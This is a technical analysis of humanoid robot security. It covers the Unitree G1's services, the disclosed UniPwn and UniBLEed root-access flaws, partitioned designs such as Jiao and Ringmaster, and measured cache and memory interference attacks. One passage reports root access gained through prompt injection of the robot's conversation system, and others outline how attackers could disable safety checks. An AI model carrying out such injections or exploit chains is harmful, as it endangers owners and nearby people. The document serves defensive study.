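| State estimation | state_estimator | The robot's own motion and posture |
| Chat | chat_go | Conversations, through a server on the internet |
| Voice interface | vui_service | Sound from the microphones |
| Video link | webrtc_bridge | Connections from the phone app |
| Bluetooth | upper_bluetooth | Messages from nearby devices |
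| Updates | ota_box and ota_update | New software from Unitree |

Only walking control and state estimation have to run on the same computer. State estimation works out how the body is tilted and moving, and the walking software constantly needs that information to keep the robot upright. The chat service can run on a separate computer because the robot doesn't need it to balance.

All these services share one eight-core processor. Walking control used the equivalent of about one and a half cores, and state estimation used almost a third of another. The voice interface used 1.15 gigabytes of memory, more than eight times as much as walking control.

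A single program, the master service, manages 26 services and starts 22 of them automatically. It can stop or restart services on request, so an attacker who controls it can switch off both the walking and chat software.

The G1 runs Linux with patches that make it respond faster but don't restrict what someone with root access can do. The robot also had a version of ROS that ROS's developers had stopped supporting in May 2023.

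The same system stays connected to the internet. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded a G1 sending data, including the torque and temperature of every joint, to outside servers every five minutes. They also found audio and video streams inside the robot, but could not confirm that it sent them to the same servers.

### Why a closed computer is not an isolated one

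Unitree installed the G1's chat service on the locomotion computer, and the master service starts it every time the robot boots. Because the chat service doesn't need to log in, restricting logins to that computer doesn't isolate the walking software from it. Isolation requires limiting what other software can do to the walking software, including software Unitree installed.

The chat service has to process data from outside, and any program that does so may contain a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with carefully chosen data. An attacker who exploits such a bug gains the chat service's privileges, plus any that other flaws on the computer make available. If those include root access, the attacker can control the walking software without needing a password.

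Unitree put a lot of work into securing the G1's computer. The robot encrypts its configuration files and creates new passwords each time it starts. Mayoral-Vilches says its security is probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. One layer of the encryption used the same key on every G1, and he recovered that key in less than 0.02 seconds. He did not break another layer, which depends on each robot's hardware.

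Even perfect encryption would have done little to protect the walking software while it was running. Encryption protects files from someone who copies them off the robot, but the robot has to decrypt them to run them, and the walking service then runs on the same computer as the chat service.

Locking owners out of the computer also makes it harder for them to defend it. They can't easily remove a chat service they never use or check for signs of a break-in. If an isolated, protected module enforced the force and motion limits, Unitree could let owners inspect and change everything on the general-purpose side without putting those limits at risk.

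### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn in the feature that lets owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access to Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids.

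One flaw affected so many models because they shared firmware, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). The models also shared a built-in encryption key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could use it on the others. Makris and Finisterre warned that the attack could spread by itself, with each infected robot searching for others nearby.

Unitree replied on 29 September. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that the company had fixed most of the problems and was about to release an update.

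Three other researchers, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, described further attacks on Unitree robots that December. In their talk abstract on the website of CCC, the German hackers' association, they report gaining root access through the robot's conversation system. They did this by prompt injection, which means giving a language model input that it wrongly treats as instructions. They also used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. Unlike a Bluetooth attacker, someone using this flaw does not have to be near the robot.

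### UniBLEed, August 2026

Eleven months after UniPwn, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to get root access to the G1's locomotion computer. He spent about three months on the work, which he named UniBLEed after Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE).

| | Chat path | Bluetooth path |
|---|---|---|
| Official number | CVE-2026-76639 | CVE-2026-76640 |
| Where it began | The chat service | The Bluetooth setup feature |
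| What the attacker needed | A connection by Ethernet or the robot's own Wi-Fi | Bluetooth range and, at the time, any Unitree account |
| Affected version | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 | G1 EDU, firmware up to 1.5.2 |
| Severity out of 10 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Result | Root access | Root access |

The versions and severity scores come from VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. Laskov points out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) that both paths require the attacker to be close to the robot.

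The Bluetooth attack used the same Wi-Fi setup feature as UniPwn but exploited different flaws. Unitree had apparently fixed the feature without moving it off the locomotion computer, so the next serious bug in it had the same consequence.

The Bluetooth path also depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which helped any logged-in user get a robot's secret key without checking that the user owned the robot.

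Laflamme used the flaw in the conversation software to help the Bluetooth attack through the Wi-Fi setup succeed, although The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats the two paths as independent. When all the services share one computer, an attacker can combine their flaws in this way.

Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another. He used two robots in one room, so the test gives little evidence of how far an infection would spread through a warehouse or a campus. Paganini writes that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but the official records cover only the EDU version. Nobody has confirmed that the attack works on other Unitree robots.

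### Fixes as of December 2026

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which stopped the Bluetooth attack as he had demonstrated it. That attack now requires an account that Unitree has linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The cloud fix doesn't repair the flaws on the robot itself, and the chat path never relied on the cloud.

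Fixing those flaws requires new firmware. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm any version that fixed them. In Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, Laflamme says that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it. His account is reasonable evidence that a fix exists but weak evidence that it works. Owners of a G1 EDU should install the update and not assume that the July change protects them.

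Unitree handled the reports well. It paid Laflamme at least $5,000 in rewards, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. Many robot makers do worse. Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports that only 127 of the 255 robot-specific flaws in a new public database had a confirmed fix.

### What Laflamme demonstrated and what he predicts

Laflamme demonstrated two ways to gain root access and an attack from one robot on another. Paganini quotes him as saying that an attacker could also spy through the cameras and microphones, make the robot say obscene things, replace its AI models, tamper with its perception and movement, and "disable collision detection and other safety checks". Laflamme adds that the robot could then run into a child or step on someone's toe.

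These are predictions, some more speculative than others. Spying is close to certain, because the voice interface already receives the microphones' sound and runs on the computer the attacker controls. Disabling a safety check is also very plausible if the check is a program on that computer, since root access lets an attacker stop any program.

Making the robot hurt a particular person takes more work. An attacker who only wants it to walk forward can use the walking software as it is. To make it kick, the attacker would have to write new control software that keeps the 35-kilogram robot balanced on one leg, or find an existing movement that works as a kick. A clumsy attempt would probably make the robot fall over, which is also dangerous for someone standing beside it.

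### Limits below the locomotion computer

The motor drives determine whether an attacker with root access could use the motors' full strength. If the drives enforce their own torque and speed limits, and the locomotion computer cannot change those limits, the G1 already has at least part of a protected module.

Public security research on the G1 does not establish whether the robot's force and motion limits are isolated from its conversation and walking software. Mayoral-Vilches found power circuits and motor connections on the same board as the main processor. He does not list a separate safety controller among the parts, but his photographs show the chest, not the electronics inside each joint. The drives may well have limits that nobody has described.

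Motor drives usually limit current to keep the motors from overheating, and that limit may be far too high to protect a person. MYBOTSHOP gives the G1's maximum joint torque as 120 newton-metres. At 30 centimetres from the joint, that torque produces a force of 400 newtons, nearly three times the 140-newton limit for clamping someone's hand.

A lower limit would not solve the problem in the legs, because they have to carry the robot. When the G1 stands on one leg, that leg supports about 343 newtons. If the knee is bent so that it sits 15 centimetres in front of the line through which the weight acts, the knee motor needs:

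343 N × 0.15 m ≈ 51 N·m

Once the leg is off the ground, the same torque can push the foot forward with considerable force. With 30 centimetres between knee and foot, the force is:

51 N·m ÷ 0.30 m ≈ 170 N

A fixed torque limit that lets the robot stand on a bent leg therefore also lets it press with more force than the limit for a hand allows. The module would need its own sensor to detect when the foot is on the ground, and would have to allow high torque only then.

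To judge how much the drives protect people, we would also need to know whether the locomotion computer can rewrite their firmware, as the Jeep's entertainment computer could rewrite the firmware on the chip that linked it to the brakes. We would also need to know whether a drive holds its last position, goes limp or keeps pushing when commands stop arriving.

### The G1 with a protected module

A safer G1 would split its computing into three parts. The chat, voice, video, Bluetooth and update services would move to a general-purpose computer. Walking control and state estimation would stay on the locomotion computer, which would have no wireless connection and would accept only a short list of requests, such as walking speed and direction. A small protected module between that computer and the motor drives would enforce limits on torque and speed.

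The EDU version already has most of the hardware needed for this separation. Its developer computer could run the chat and voice services, although Unitree would then have to keep its own software on a machine that owners control. A robot with only one computer would need a second one or a secure way to divide the chip.

Walking control should stay outside the protected module because it is large and changes often. Checking limits is much simpler. Comparing 43 joint torques with their limits 1,000 times a second takes 43,000 comparisons per second, which a cheap microcontroller can manage. Even if an attacker exploited one of the few requests the locomotion computer accepts and took control of the walking software, the module would still limit the motors.

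The table assumes that the module works as intended and that nothing on the general-purpose side can change its settings.

| Attack path | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Chat service | Spy, speak through the robot and request any permitted movement |
| Bluetooth setup | The same, and spread to other robots nearby |
| Prompt injection | Give the robot any harmful task that stays within its limits |
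| Unitree's cloud | Request permitted movements from many robots at once |
| Developer computer | Request any permitted movement, but not switch off the walking service while the robot stands |
| Firmware updates | Replace the general-purpose software, and the limits too if the module accepts unsigned updates |

Spying would be as easy as before, since the cameras and microphones serve the general-purpose side. A switch that cuts their power would help, but nobody could talk with the robot while its microphones were off. The attack could also still spread, because an infected robot needs only its Bluetooth radio to reach the next one.

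Theft would remain possible too. Laflamme imagined someone walking his robot off a campus, and the module would permit walking. At half a metre a second, the G1 would cover 30 metres in a minute. The module could stop the robot from leaving a set area only if it had trustworthy location data.

The module could make collisions less harmful by capping the robot's walking speed, although an attacker could still disable obstacle detection that relied on cameras and recognition software on the general-purpose side. A 35-kilogram robot has 70 joules of kinetic energy at two metres a second, but only about 4.4 joules at half a metre a second. The cap would have to apply to the body's overall speed rather than to each leg, because a robot that stumbles needs to move a leg quickly to catch itself.

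The module could do very little to protect a person's toes. A G1 that steps on someone's foot presses down with up to its full weight, even at the lowest speed and with every motor within its limits. Cutting power to the motors wouldn't help, because the robot would fall over. A wide, soft sole would spread the load, and an attacker couldn't change the sole through software.

The update path needs the most care because it is the only entry in the table that could remove the limits. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates and links to a public exploit for it. If the protected module received its updates through the same system, an attacker who learned to forge them could install a version with no limits. The module therefore needs its own signature check and physical button, and should accept updates only while the robot is sitting down.

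## Dividing one chip between control and applications in the Jiao design

A robot like the G1 could have a protected module without a second computer if its maker divided one chip securely. The Jiao design, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the robot company OpenMind published in May 2026, divides a chip into three partitions: one for Linux and user applications, one for motor control and one for a small safety program called the Safe IO Cell. Yen and colleagues used Jailhouse, an existing open-source hypervisor from Siemens, and added software that passes settings between partitions and stops the robot when something goes wrong.

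### How the hardware keeps partitions apart

An Arm processor runs software at several levels of privilege. Applications have the least, an operating system such as Linux has more, and a hypervisor has more still. An attacker with root access can control Linux and its applications but not the hypervisor beneath them. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) compares Jailhouse with three other open-source hypervisors and describes the hardware features all four use.

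The simplest way to divide the chip is to give each partition whole processor cores, which no other partition's software can use. Texas Instruments' *Jailhouse*, a guide for users of the company's chips, explains that Linux starts with every core and loses some when someone creates a new partition. A busy application on Linux then cannot take processor time from motor control. Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* that this wastes capacity, because one partition's idle core cannot run a busy partition's software.

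Memory must also be divided, because all the cores share the same memory chips. Software refers to memory by address, and the processor looks up each address in a table to find where the data is. Linux controls these tables for its own applications. Under a hypervisor, the processor then looks up the result in another set of tables, the second-stage page tables, which only the hypervisor can change. If these have no entry for the Safe IO Cell's memory, Linux can't reach that memory by changing its own tables. When Linux or one of its applications tries to access it, the processor hands control to the hypervisor.

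The tables divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. They also determine which partition can use a device, because software controls a device by writing to particular addresses. If the controls for a brake relay and a status light were on the same page, the hypervisor would have to give a partition both or neither, or check every access itself. Martins and Pinto warn that designers sometimes cannot securely divide the controls for clocks, resets and power. An attacker who could switch off the clock for the Safe IO Cell's devices could disable them without access to the cell's memory.

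Interrupts are signals that make a core stop what it is doing and respond to a device or timer. One shared unit on the chip sends them to the right cores. If Linux could change that unit's settings freely, an attacker could divert the timer signals that motor control depends on. The hypervisor therefore intercepts changes to the shared settings and lets each partition change only those for its own interrupts.

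Some devices, such as network cards and neural-network accelerators, can access memory without going through a core, so page tables that apply only to the cores do not restrict them. An attacker who controlled Linux could use such a device to overwrite the Safe IO Cell. Arm's System Memory Management Unit (SMMU) prevents this by checking devices' memory accesses. Yen and colleagues mention page tables and interrupt routing but not an SMMU. Without one or an equivalent, the partitions would contain most bugs in Linux but not a capable attacker.

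The partitions also have to exchange data so that the robot can be given tasks. Jailhouse provides a region of memory that several partitions can access, with a "doorbell" that triggers an interrupt in another partition to announce a message. Kiszka (2020), in *[RFC] ivshmem v2*, specifies sections that every partition can write and output sections that only one partition can write, so the receiver knows which partition a message in an output section came from. Martins and Pinto measured a delay of about 1.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a Jailhouse notification, a small fraction of Jiao's 1,000-microsecond control cycle. The hypervisor does not inspect the messages, so the partitions have to check them.

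### Linux, motor control and the Safe IO Cell

| Partition | What it runs | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | ROS 2, perception and user applications | Devices that the other partitions don't need |
| Real-time control | The motor control loop | The network to the motor drives |
| Safe IO Cell | A safety monitor | The motor-enable, brake and emergency-stop lines |

In this design, Linux has no direct path to the motors, so root access to Linux would not be enough to command them directly. This is a large improvement on the G1, where the chat service and the walking software share one operating system.

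The force limit is a setting in the control partition, and the Safe IO Cell is a second safeguard. The cell monitors heartbeats and checks commanded values against "predefined envelopes" (permitted ranges). If a heartbeat stops or a value is out of range, the cell can cut motor power and apply the brakes. The robot then stays stopped until an operator acknowledges the fault.

The Safe IO Cell gets its information from the shared-memory channels between Linux and the control partition, and Yen and colleagues do not describe it as having force or position sensors of its own. An attacker who took over the control partition could therefore keep the heartbeats going and report gentle commands while sending harder ones to the motors. To take over the partition, the attacker would need a flaw in the code that reads messages from Linux, like the one in the Nissan Leaf's second chip. Both the control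 partition and the Safe IO Cell therefore belong to the trusted computing base.

### A request to change a force limit

Suppose a restaurant owner uses an app to raise a serving robot's force limit from 80 to 100 newtons.

1. The app declares the range it considers valid, say 0 to 120 newtons, and submits the new value. The interface resembles the one ROS programmers already use for settings.
2. A service on Linux checks that 100 is within the declared range and packages the update.
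3. An encoder adds a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp, then writes the message to shared memory.
4. The doorbell interrupts the control partition.
5. The control partition checks the message. If it is valid, the partition applies the whole update at once, so the motors never run on a half-finished set of changes. Otherwise, the partition rejects it.
6. The control partition sends back an acknowledgement. If the update failed, the robot keeps its old limit of 80 newtons and Linux tries again.

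The Safe IO Cell monitors the exchange and compares the values with its envelopes.

This procedure works well against honest mistakes. If the owner types 1,000 instead of 100, the service rejects the value and the robot keeps the old limit. The owner also doesn't need to know about shared memory or real-time software. Yen and colleagues see this as the main difference between robots and cars, whose makers fix such settings at the factory.

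### What the message checks catch

Jiao's checks follow the "black channel" principle from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. Engineers assume that whatever carries a message, such as a cable, a radio link or shared memory, may damage, lose, delay, repeat or reorder it, so the software at both ends has to detect all of these errors. Engineers can then use an ordinary network without proving that it is reliable, which saves a great deal of work.

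| Error | How Jiao detects it | Response to a single error | Response if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged message | CRC-32C, a 32-bit checksum | Discard and retry | Safe stop |
| Repeated or reordered message | Sequence number | Discard | Restricted operation |
| Late message | Timestamp | Restricted operation | Safe stop |
| Lost message | Timeout or missing heartbeat | Retry | The Safe IO Cell stops the robot |

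The Jiao design needs several checks because each one misses some errors. A repeated message still has a valid checksum, since nothing damaged it, and a late message can have both a valid checksum and the expected sequence number. The OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, which covers the same problem for an industrial protocol, also includes sender identifiers to catch messages from the wrong source. Jiao's list of errors omits this case, although output sections in shared memory would handle it.

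Engineers can calculate how often a false message would get past such checks, but only if it arises by accident. The method in *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) assumes by default that each device produces one message every 1,000 hours that could pass for a safety message. It multiplies that rate by the probability that each field in the message is right by chance. With a 32-bit checksum as the only check, the rate of undetected false messages is:

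10⁻³ × 2⁻³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ per hour

That is about one every 490 million years. An attacker who forges the checksum raises the factor of 2⁻³² to 1. Åkerberg and Björkman (2009) demonstrated this problem in *Exploring Network Security in PROFIsafe* by altering safety-related data in a black-channel protocol for factory networks.

*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a protocol that uses a message authentication code as well as a checksum. As with navigation commands, an authentication code would not help against an attacker who controlled the legitimate sender, which in Jiao runs on Linux. Jiao's encoder would add a valid checksum, the right sequence number and a fresh timestamp to any value the attacker chose.

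### Who sets the permitted range

In the Jiao design, the application sets the permitted range that determines whether 100 newtons counts as safe. An attacker who controlled Linux could declare a range of 0 to 1,000 newtons and then request 900. The service on Linux would accept the request, and the attacker could also bypass that service.

The control partition's validation of each update and the Safe IO Cell's envelopes might still stop the change. But Yen and colleagues do not specify what the control partition compares a new force limit with, who sets the envelopes or how anyone changes them. If the maker fixes the envelopes when it builds the robot, they are limits that no application can raise. If applications can widen them through the same service, the envelopes give no protection against an attacker on Linux.

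The safest arrangement would let applications narrow the permitted range but never widen it. A restaurant's app could lower the maximum force from 120 to 100 newtons when children are present. Raising it to 150 would require the precautions already described for a cobot's safety configuration, such as a signature and a physical button.

### What the timing tests measured

Yen and colleagues tested whether partitions protect motor control from delays. They recorded the network traffic to the drives of a six-jointed arm for 10 minutes without partitions and 10 minutes with them, while the same perception workload ran on the same chip. The control loop was supposed to repeat 1,000 times a second, and jitter is how far each cycle's length differed from the typical length.

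| Measure | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of jitter | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Jitter that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Worst jitter | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles with jitter above 50 µs | 2.04% | None |
| Missed cycles | None | None |

The much steadier timing helps when several motors have to move in step, but it matters less for the safety of people nearby. An arm moving at one metre a second travels about a third of a millimetre during the worst delay without partitions, which would hardly change the force of a collision. Neither setup missed a cycle, which the researchers defined as a gap of more than two milliseconds.

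Ten minutes is also too short to rule out rare delays. The recording covers about 600,000 cycles, so a delay occurring once in a million cycles would probably not appear in it, even though it would happen three or four times an hour on a running robot.

The workload was ordinary robot software. A hostile program could put far more pressure on the caches and memory that the partitions still share. Yen and colleagues did not attack the system, and they leave fault injection to future work. They also report no performance measurements for the Safe IO Cell or the settings service. The tests are therefore good evidence that partitions steady the control loop, but they provide no direct evidence that a force limit would still be enforced during an attack.

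### Linux starts first

Unlike most hypervisors, Jailhouse starts after an operating system is already running. Siemens explains in the project's documentation that Linux boots first, loads the hypervisor and then gives up some of its hardware to new partitions. Jailhouse can be very small because Linux does the complicated work of preparing the chip. Martins and Pinto counted about 12,000 lines of code, including its Linux driver, compared with 67,000 for Xen, a hypervisor originally designed for servers and desktops. But they say the Linux partition is arguably part of every other partition's trusted computing base, because it helps to load and manage them.

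In a robot, the general-purpose side therefore loads the protected module. An attacker who made lasting changes to Linux could replace the Safe IO Cell's program or its envelopes before the next start-up, and the page tables would then protect the attacker's version.

Linux also keeps some control while the robot is running. According to Jailhouse's *Hypervisor Interface for Cells*, only the Linux partition can create or destroy other partitions or switch off the hypervisor. When it destroys a partition, Linux gets back the hardware it gave up to that partition, which in Jiao could include the motor-enable and brake lines.

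A running partition can block this. The hypervisor normally requests a partition's agreement before shutting it down, and a partition can also lock the whole configuration. However, the hypervisor skips the request if the partition's configuration file is set that way or if the partition has reported its own failure. *Hard Partitioning for Linux* (Kiszka, 2015) distinguishes an "open model", which is enough if Linux is trustworthy, from a "safety model", in which chosen partitions vote on such decisions. A robot whose designers assume that Linux may be compromised needs the safety model. Yen and colleagues do not say which model they used.

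Starting Linux first also delays the protection. In Martins and Pinto's tests, a small real-time operating system took 1.7 seconds to start on its own and 6.2 seconds under Jailhouse. The motors must stay off during that time, so the motor-enable circuit has to be off by default.

Bao, another small hypervisor, does not rely on Linux. The chip's firmware starts Bao, which then starts the partitions. If the firmware first checks the signatures of Bao and the safety program, an attacker with root access cannot replace either one. Start-up can still be slow. The same real-time system took 5.7 seconds to start under Bao when Linux was starting alongside it. Bao also seems the better choice for a new robot because its developers are still working on it. Mignerey and colleagues found that Jailhouse had received no code changes since January 2023, whereas version 2.0.0 of Bao came out in March 2026.

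### TrustZone and Ringmaster

Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a normal world, where Linux runs, and a secure world with memory and devices that Linux cannot access. Each core can switch between the two. In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) observe that makers of drones, cars and similar machines seem to use TrustZone mostly for secure start-up and cryptography. Their system uses it to keep time-critical programs running even when an attacker controls Linux.

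Jiao keeps motor control running by giving it its own cores. In Ringmaster, a protected program can share a core with Linux because a small operating system in the secure world controls when Linux runs. Linux and each protected program have a fixed time budget, and a timer that Linux cannot turn off interrupts it regularly, so Linux cannot keep control of the core.

Drivers for critical devices, such as serial links and motor networks, are in the secure world. Drivers for files and the internet would need far too much code, so Linux provides these services. To use them, a protected program leaves a request in shared memory and carries on without waiting. If Linux doesn't respond, the program can still read its sensors and control its devices.

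Ringmaster's software library copies each reply's status into private memory before the program uses it. Jiao's control partition needs a similar precaution when it receives a force limit. If the partition checked the message in memory that Linux could still write to, an attacker could change the limit after the check but before the partition used it.

Habeeb and Chen tested Ringmaster on a drone that had to avoid an obstacle coming into view mid-flight. When they ran the route-planning program on ordinary Linux and killed it, the drone failed the test. When the program ran under Ringmaster, the drone avoided the obstacle even after they used up Linux's resources or crashed Linux.

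This is better evidence of isolation than Jiao's timing test, because the researchers deliberately disrupted the Linux side. But they excluded contention for caches and memory, as well as flaws in Ringmaster's own roughly 28,000 lines of code. The drone's Raspberry Pi lacks the memory protection that TrustZone normally relies on, so the researchers used second-stage page tables, as Jailhouse does.

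Linux can send Ringmaster a request to start a protected program, but the secure operating system loads the program and controls its memory. The design makes it optional to check that the program is genuine, but a robot maker should make this check compulsory, or an attacker might be able to start a fake program with access to the motors. Habeeb and Chen do not describe how to update the protected programs or the secure operating system. An Arm chip's secure firmware runs before Linux, so a maker could use that firmware to check the signature of any update that Linux had downloaded.

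### A separate safety core

Some chips have a small additional core that never runs Linux. Jiao's test chip has a dedicated real-time core, but Yen and colleagues do not say what they used it for. In *A Safe and Secure ROS 2 Multi-Domain Architecture*, Biondi and Thoresen (2023) present a commercial design that separates motor control and collision avoidance from planning and perception. The design is for an AMD chip that has microcontroller-class cores alongside larger application cores.

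A safety core can have its own memory and run without a hypervisor, which removes the hypervisor from the trusted computing base. It still shares a power supply with the rest of the chip, and it can overheat when the other cores do.

Certification used to be a serious obstacle to sharing a chip. *Linux in mixed-criticality systems* (Corbet, 2018) reports that the Linux developer Thomas Gleixner called one such project "a pipe dream" because no processor large enough had a safety certificate. By 2023, AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ was certified, according to Biondi and Thoresen. Martins and Pinto ran their tests on a chip from that family.

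How separate the core is depends on what loads its program. On some chips the core starts from its own boot code, while on others Linux loads the program. A safety core that accepts any program from Linux has the same weakness as the Jeep's linking chip.

| Way of dividing the chip | What starts the safety software | How an attacker on Linux might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailhouse partition, as in Jiao | Linux, after loading the hypervisor | By changing the files before start-up, or by destroying the partition if it cannot refuse |
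| Secure world, as in Ringmaster | The secure operating system, sometimes at Linux's request | By supplying a false program, if the maker leaves out the optional check |
| Separate safety core | The core's own boot code or Linux, depending on the chip | By supplying new firmware, if the core does not check signatures |

A designer can combine these methods. Jiao's Safe IO Cell does little work, so it could run on a separate safety core that starts first and accepts only signed updates, while Linux and motor control share the larger cores under a hypervisor. If an attacker used Linux to replace the motor control software, the safety core would still control the motor power. It would need its own force and position sensors to determine when to cut it.

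## Experiments on interference through shared caches, memory and buses

A hypervisor can stop Linux from reading or changing the protected module's memory, but software on Linux can still make the module run late. Each partition has its own cores and addresses, but all the cores usually reach main memory through the same cache and bus. Hypervisor scheduling doesn't prevent the resulting delays. Mignerey and colleagues define isolation in time as a guarantee of processor time and explicitly exclude delays from caches and memory.

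Suppose a control loop runs 1,000 times a second and needs 300 µs per cycle when nothing else is running. Each cycle must finish within 1,000 µs, so the loop can tolerate a slowdown of about 3.3 times (1,000 ÷ 300). If a cycle takes four times as long, it needs 1,200 µs and misses its deadline.

Contention only slows the part of the loop that waits for shared hardware. If the loop spends 240 µs on calculations in its own core and 60 µs waiting for the shared cache or memory, and that waiting becomes k times longer, the loop meets its deadline as long as:

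240 + 60k ≤ 1,000

Here k can be as high as 12.7. A small program is harder to delay because it can fit into a core's private cache. A check that compares a few dozen joint torques with their limits fits easily, but a check that processes camera images does not.

### What the partitions still share

The cores all share a larger cache behind their private ones. A program in another partition can fill this shared cache with its own data and push out the module's data, which the module then has to fetch from the much slower main memory.

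The shared cache can also stop accepting requests for a while. It has a few internal buffers for unfinished requests, and when they are full, every core has to wait. Reaching data that is already in the cache then takes hundreds of processor cycles instead of a few.

Main memory consists of banks that work in parallel, but each bank can open only one row of data at a time. If programs keep requesting different rows in the same bank, it has to close one row and open another for every request. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, calculated the effect for a bank that needs 60 nanoseconds per row and delivers 64 bytes each time:

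64 bytes ÷ 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s

In one experiment, the measured memory bandwidth was 1.04 GB/s on a Jetson Orin AGX, an NVIDIA computer often used in robots. Its memory can reach its peak rate of 204.8 GB/s only when requests spread across its banks.

The bus carries requests between cores, devices and memory, so heavy traffic from one partition delays the others. Devices also share an IOMMU, such as Arm's SMMU, which translates the addresses they use and keeps recent translations in a small cache. When one partition's devices fill that cache, the IOMMU has to look up translations for other partitions' devices again, which delays their transfers.

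### Three 2025 studies on one board

Three studies measured these effects on the ZCU104, a development board with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and a one-megabyte shared cache. All three used the Bao hypervisor.

In *SP-IMPact*, Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025) ran Linux with a set of car and industrial benchmarks in one partition. A second partition used three cores to read or write continuously. An image-processing benchmark took 4.37 milliseconds alone and 9.83 milliseconds with this interference, or 2.25 times as long.

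*H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured a slowdown of up to 2.3 times in a similar arrangement. With that slowdown, the 300 µs control loop would take 690 µs and still meet its deadline, but a loop that takes 450 µs when running alone would take 1,035 µs and miss it.

The third study, *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025), measured data transfers by devices rather than programs running on a core. One device made 16-byte transfers while another partition's transfers competed for the same IOMMU translation cache. The average transfer time rose from 185 to about 273 nanoseconds, and the worst case was 1.79 times slower than without interference. With the IOMMU off, the same competing traffic added only about 5 per cent on average, so address translation caused most of the delay.

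The IOMMU added a delay of about 100 nanoseconds to each transfer, whatever its size. This cut the data rate by about a third for 16-byte transfers but hardly affected it for 4-kilobyte ones. If a robot with 43 joints needed one small transfer to command each joint and another to read its sensor, 86 delays in a row would add 8.6 µs. That is less than 1 per cent of the control cycle, far too little to justify giving up the IOMMU's protection.

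### Deliberate attacks

Attacks can cause much longer delays. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) ran a test program on one core of a Raspberry Pi 3 and hostile programs on the other three. The hostile programs had no special privileges, so an attacker could deliver them in an ordinary app. The test program, which used the shared cache constantly, ran up to 346 times slower. Image-processing benchmarks ran up to 81 times slower, and benchmarks that mostly fitted in the private cache ran up to 5.4 times slower.

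The Raspberry Pi 3 has the same Cortex-A53 cores as the ZCU104, where the worst slowdown was 2.3 times. The benchmarks and the rest of the chip differed, so a robot maker can't rely on measurements from another board, even one with the same cores.

Later studies caused long delays with less traffic by concentrating requests on a single bank. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) targeted one bank of the shared cache, and the 2026 study by Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues targeted one bank of main memory. On a Raspberry Pi 5, hostile programs that wrote less than 440 MB/s to one memory bank made a test program run 88 times slower. Programs that spread far more traffic across all the banks slowed it less.

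The table applies the largest slowdown from each experiment to the whole 300 µs loop. This is pessimistic for a loop that rarely uses shared memory.

| Source | Board | Slowdown | The 300 µs loop would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, *SP-IMPact* | ZCU104 | 2.25 times | 0.68 ms |
| Oliveira and colleagues | ZCU104 | 2.3 times | 0.69 ms |
| Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 | BeagleV Ahead | 3.5 times | 1.05 ms |
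| Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 | Raspberry Pi 4 | 8.7 times | 2.6 ms |
| Sullivan and colleagues, 2026 | Raspberry Pi 5 | 88 times | 26 ms |
| Bechtel and Yun | Raspberry Pi 3 | 346 times | 104 ms |

Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *SBA* slowdowns of more than 1,000 times on Intel and AMD desktop and server machines. Again, the attacker needed no special privileges. Those machines differ from typical robot controllers, but the result shows that faster memory has not solved the problem.

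Ordinary workloads are much less disruptive. In *LITHE*, Lim and Clites (2026) ran a robot's 1,000-hertz control loop on a Raspberry Pi 4B while demanding but harmless programs ran on another core. Over five minutes, handing a command to the motor link took at most 98.3 µs, and the loop missed no deadlines. Like Jiao's jitter test, this experiment included no hostile programs.

### Cache colouring

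Cache colouring prevents one partition from pushing another's data out of the shared cache. The location of data in main memory determines where it can go in the cache, so the hypervisor can divide the cache by choosing which memory each partition gets.

1. The hypervisor groups the possible cache locations into "colours". On the ZCU104, Bao uses eight, so each colour covers 128 kilobytes of the one-megabyte cache.
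2. The designer assigns some colours to the protected module, say two, and the other six to Linux.
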